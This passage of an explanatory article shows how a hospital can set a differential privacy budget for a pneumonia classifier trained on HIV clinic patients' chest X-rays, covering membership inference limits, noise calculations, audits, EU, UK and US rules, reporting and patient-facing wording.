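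The method uses the original definition of differential privacy, which has no delta, and the paper leaves other versions to future work. For DP-SGD, the method would require more noise than necessary. A hospital can still adopt the practice of writing down the odds it will tolerate before anyone has seen an accuracy figure.

### A hospital with 20,000 patients

Suppose a hospital group has chest X-rays from 20,000 patients at its HIV clinics, at most three per patient, and wants to train a classifier that detects pneumonia. It is considering a public download of the classifier and a version that only its own staff can use.

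Membership inference is the most important attack here because every participant has HIV, so anyone who shows that a patient was in the dataset learns her diagnosis. For the same reason, Pathiraja and Reiter's formula for a disease has nothing to limit. The attacker has a copy of the patient's X-ray and believes there is a 1% chance that she attends one of the clinics.

For the public version, the hospital decides that a positive result should no more than double that suspicion. If the attack wrongly flags 1% of outsiders and detects a share $t$ of members, a positive result takes a 1% suspicion to

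$$\frac{0.01\,t}{0.01\,t + 0.99 \times 0.01}.$$

To keep the suspicion at about 2%, the detection rate $t$ can be at most 2%. For the internal version, the hospital accepts a detection rate of 10%, which raises the suspicion to about 9%.

The Gaussian formula turns each limit into a value of $\mu$. For the public version, $\mu = \Phi^{-1}(0.02) - \Phi^{-1}(0.01) = 0.27$. The noise then depends on how the hospital trains. Suppose each patient has a 1 in 10 chance of entering a batch, so that a batch holds about 2,000 patients, and training takes 500 steps. The program clips once per patient, so the guarantee covers all her X-rays. A standard approximation for DP-SGD,

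$$\mu \approx \frac{B\sqrt{T}}{N}\sqrt{e^{1/\sigma^2}-1},$$

gives the noise multipliers below. The hospital should confirm them with a numerical accountant before it trains anything.

| | Public download | Inside the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Highest detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2% | 10% |
| A 1% suspicion after a positive result | 2% | 9% |
| $\mu$ | 0.27 | 1.04 |
| Epsilon at a delta of 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
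| Worst-case attacker's best balanced accuracy | 55% | 70% |
| Noise multiplier | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Noise multiplier if calculated from epsilon and delta alone | 11.7 | 4.0 |

So the public model needs an epsilon of about 1 and the internal one about 4.6, with the same patients, network and attack. An epsilon of 8 allows a detection rate of 25%, which is above both limits.

These limits apply to a test that answers only yes or no. An attacker who weighs the exact strength of the evidence will sometimes do better. If the patient's X-rays were in the training set, then in 99% of training runs the attacker's initial 1% suspicion would stay below about 2% for the public model and about 17% for the internal one.

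If the developers had protected each image separately at an epsilon of 1, a patient with three X-rays could have three times the $\mu$. Her epsilon would be about 3.5, and the detection rate could reach 6.6%, more than three times the public limit.

#### Why the internal limit is looser

Keeping the model inside the hospital doesn't change the mathematical privacy guarantee. An employee with the parameters can attack them as well as a stranger could. But fewer people can try, and the hospital can require a login, record every query, show only a yes-or-no answer, and dismiss anyone who misuses the system.

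On the other hand, staff are the people most likely to have the patient's X-ray, and the colleague who suspects that she attends the clinic may be one of them. If any employee can copy the model to a laptop, the 10% limit is hard to defend, and the hospital should use the public limit for both versions.

The looser budget also can't be tightened once the model is trained. If someone leaks the internal model, or the hospital later decides to publish it, the public gets a model with an epsilon of 4.6. Training a second model for the public at an epsilon of 1 is much better for patients, because the public would have only the stricter model. Against anyone who obtained both, the patients' combined guarantee would be a $\mu$ of 1.08, or an epsilon of about 4.8.

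#### Check the accuracy

The public model has 3.6 times as much noise as the internal one, which matters most for rare findings. If 1% of patients have a finding, each batch includes about 20 of them, and together they can push the network by up to $20C$, where $C$ is the clipping bound. That is well above the noise in any one direction, which is $8.3C$ for the public model and $2.3C$ for the internal one. If only 40 of the 20,000 patients have the finding, each batch includes about four of them, and their combined push is at most $4C$, which is below the public model's noise. The public model may learn very little about the finding, even though these pushes add up over 500 steps.

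For pneumonia, a network pretrained on other chest X-rays may lose only a few points. Before training, the hospital should set a minimum sensitivity, both overall and for the patient group the model serves worst. It should choose the training settings on public X-rays so that tuning doesn't use up the privacy budget. If the public model misses the minimum, the hospital can look for better pretraining or more patients, or keep the model internal. If it instead raises the acceptable risk until the model passes, it is choosing the budget based on accuracy.

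#### Audit the patients who stand out

An audit can't justify less noise, because a better attack may appear next year, but it can reveal a fault in the code. A first check that takes little computation is to compare the network's errors on its training images with its errors on new ones. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (Dodd, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) used the pattern of these errors to predict how many members LiRA would detect at a 0.1% false alarm rate. Across ten kinds of image network and four public datasets, none of them medical, the predictions were typically off by 3.6 percentage points. The public model's guarantee limits detection to about 0.2% of members at that false alarm rate, so the check is far too imprecise to confirm the guarantee and can catch only a gross failure.

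It also gives one figure for the whole model, so the hospital still has to test individuals. The hospital could pick patients with rare implants or unusual anatomy, especially those with three images, and train many models with and without each patient. Suppose that for one patient, 1,000 models trained without their images give 10 false alarms, and 1,000 trained with them give 50 correct detections. The public limit allows about 20 detections, so 50 strongly suggests a fault, provided the auditor chose the threshold on separate models. The hospital shouldn't publish results for named or recognisable patients, because the budget doesn't cover the audit's use of their scans.

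### What the rules require

Current rules in the EU, the UK and the US require an assessment of how likely it is that someone could identify a patient or extract their data. None of them sets a specific epsilon for a medical imaging model.

Near and Darais's guidelines for NIST, finalized in March 2025, are advisory. In the 2023 draft, NIST described an epsilon of 1 or less as conservative and the choice of epsilon as an open question. In an older blog post, NIST had called anything below 5 conservative and suggested that 5 to 20 could also give robust protection in a variety of settings. When the final version came out, NIST quoted Gary Howarth, who co-wrote it, as saying there was "no simple answer" for balancing privacy with usefulness. The draft recommends protecting all of a person's data together by default, which supports treating the patient as the unit.

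In the EU, a model is outside data protection law only if it is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set out a test in its Opinion 28/2024. According to Hunton's *EDPB publishes opinion on processing of personal data*, the likelihood that someone extracts training data from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains it through queries, even by accident. Regulators decide case by case. According to PSC Europe's *Processing personal data in AI models*, they should consider measures such as differential privacy, tests against membership inference and other attacks, and detailed records of how the developer trained the model. A hospital that followed the procedure above would have most of those records, but a low epsilon alone wouldn't be enough to show that its model is anonymous.

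The EU Court of Justice has since endorsed a relative view of identifiability in case C-413/23 P, *EDPS v SRB*, under which the same data can be personal for one holder and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted on 7 July, follow this approach, as Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains. The consultation ran until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), so the final text may differ.

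Keeping the model internal reduces the number of possible attackers, but probably makes it harder to argue that the model is anonymous in the hospital's hands. The hospital has the patients' names and the X-rays to compare with the model, which a stranger who downloads the public model does not have. The hospital should therefore expect to treat the internal model as patient data.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office also published guidance on anonymisation in 2025. Dodd and colleagues consider detection at a low false alarm rate a suitable measure for both that guidance and the EU's test, because it counts the people an attacker can identify with confidence. In the US, the health privacy law HIPAA allows an expert to certify that the risk of identification is "very small", but it sets no numerical threshold and requires the expert to document the reasons.

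#### The 0.09 threshold

For published clinical trial reports, European Medicines Agency guidance recommends that the chance of re-identifying a participant be at most 0.09, or about 1 in 11. Converting this probability to an epsilon requires a baseline chance of success. If a hospital applied the same limit to an attacker trying to pick the right patient from a list, the largest epsilon allowed under the Gaussian formula would be about 8.5 for 1,000 equally likely candidates and just over 1 for 20.

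#### Does the GDPR require an epsilon of 3?

*Privacy-preserving verification of preprocessing in federated learning for genomic data* (Li, Halimi and colleagues, 2026) states that healthcare consortia typically set epsilon at 3 or less to satisfy US guidelines on sharing genomic data and Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Its only reference for this is a general handbook on the GDPR. Recital 26 refers to all the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone, and does not give a value for epsilon.

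The epsilon of 3 in their own experiment also applies to one genetic value, not to a whole person. Each site randomly changes some of the values it shares, and at this setting a value stays the same with probability $e^3/(e^3+2)$, or 91%. A site shares 100 values for each person, so the budget for one person adds up to 300.

Li and colleagues report that a membership attack detected fewer than 5% of participants when they set its false alarm rate at 5%. That is no better than guessing, but it may reflect a weak attack more than strong privacy. About 91 of the 100 values in each shared row are unchanged, so an attacker who compared someone's genome with each row would probably do much better. The paper does not justify telling an ethics committee that an epsilon of 3 satisfies the GDPR.

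### What to report

In *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experts what a label for differential privacy should contain. All wanted the privacy parameters. Eight stressed the privacy unit, and seven said people often overlook it. One remarked that "everything besides epsilon is overlooked".

The experts disagreed about some of the rest. One considered the clipping bound redundant once the guarantee is known, and others worried that organisations would use accuracy figures to persuade people to accept weaker privacy. Test results against attacks are easier to understand than epsilon, but one expert warned that averages can hide the worst cases. There is a strong case for including all three for a medical model, because readers need the settings to recalculate the guarantee and doctors need to know what the model misses. The table shows what the hospital might publish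 with its public classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release and access | Classifier parameters, free to download |
| Privacy unit | One patient, with up to three X-rays |
| Neighbouring datasets | One patient added or removed |
| Guarantee | $\mu$ of 0.27; epsilon of 1.0 at a delta of 1 in 100,000 |
| Training | DP-SGD with Poisson sampling of patients at 0.1, 500 steps, noise multiplier 8.3, the clipping bound, and a divisor fixed in advance |
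| Software | Library, version and accountant |
| Data outside the budget | Pretraining images, any search for settings, validation and test patients |
| Attack and limit | Membership inference; at most 2% detection at 1% false alarms |
| Audit | Kinds of patient tested, number of models, result with its uncertainty |
| Diagnostic performance | Sensitivity and specificity with and without privacy, overall and for the worst-served group |
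| Other releases | Combined $\mu$ for the same patients, and who keeps the count |

NIST's draft likewise recommends reporting all the original parameters so others can recalculate epsilon at a different delta. The hospital could also submit the entry to a public registry like the one discussed in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025).

### Explain it to patients

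A budget figure such as 1.0 is not useful to most patients. Kulynych and colleagues cite three user studies, including one by Nanayakkara and colleagues from 2023, as evidence that people understand the guarantee best when it is stated as a risk. Dibia and colleagues describe one study in which written descriptions did little to convey the guarantee, and another in which giving the risk as numbers improved understanding, although people with weak number skills still struggled. Metaphors such as a blurred photograph also helped, but some people misread them. The blurred photograph would be a poor choice in radiology, because patients might think the hospital had blurred the X-ray their doctor relies on.

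A statement for the public release might read:

> We would like to use chest X-rays from about 20,000 patients of our clinics, including yours, to train a computer program that looks for pneumonia. Anyone will be able to download the program, but we will not publish the X-rays. Someone who already has a copy of your X-ray could use the program to try to find out whether you are one of these patients. We add random noise during training to make this difficult. If a test wrongly picks out 10 of every 1,000 people whose X-rays we did not use, even the best such test would pick out about 20 of every 1,000 people whose X-rays we did use. This protection covers all your X-rays in this project. It does not protect against theft of our records, or against what someone could learn by examining your X-ray. Before training starts, you can ask us to leave your X-rays out, and your care will not change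 if you do.

For the internal model, the second paragraph would describe staff access and the 20 would become 100. Both figures are "of every 1,000", so patients can compare them without working out a percentage. The hospital should first try the statement on a few patients and ask them to explain it back. If they believe that nobody could ever find out, the wording is misleading, even though every number in it is correct.
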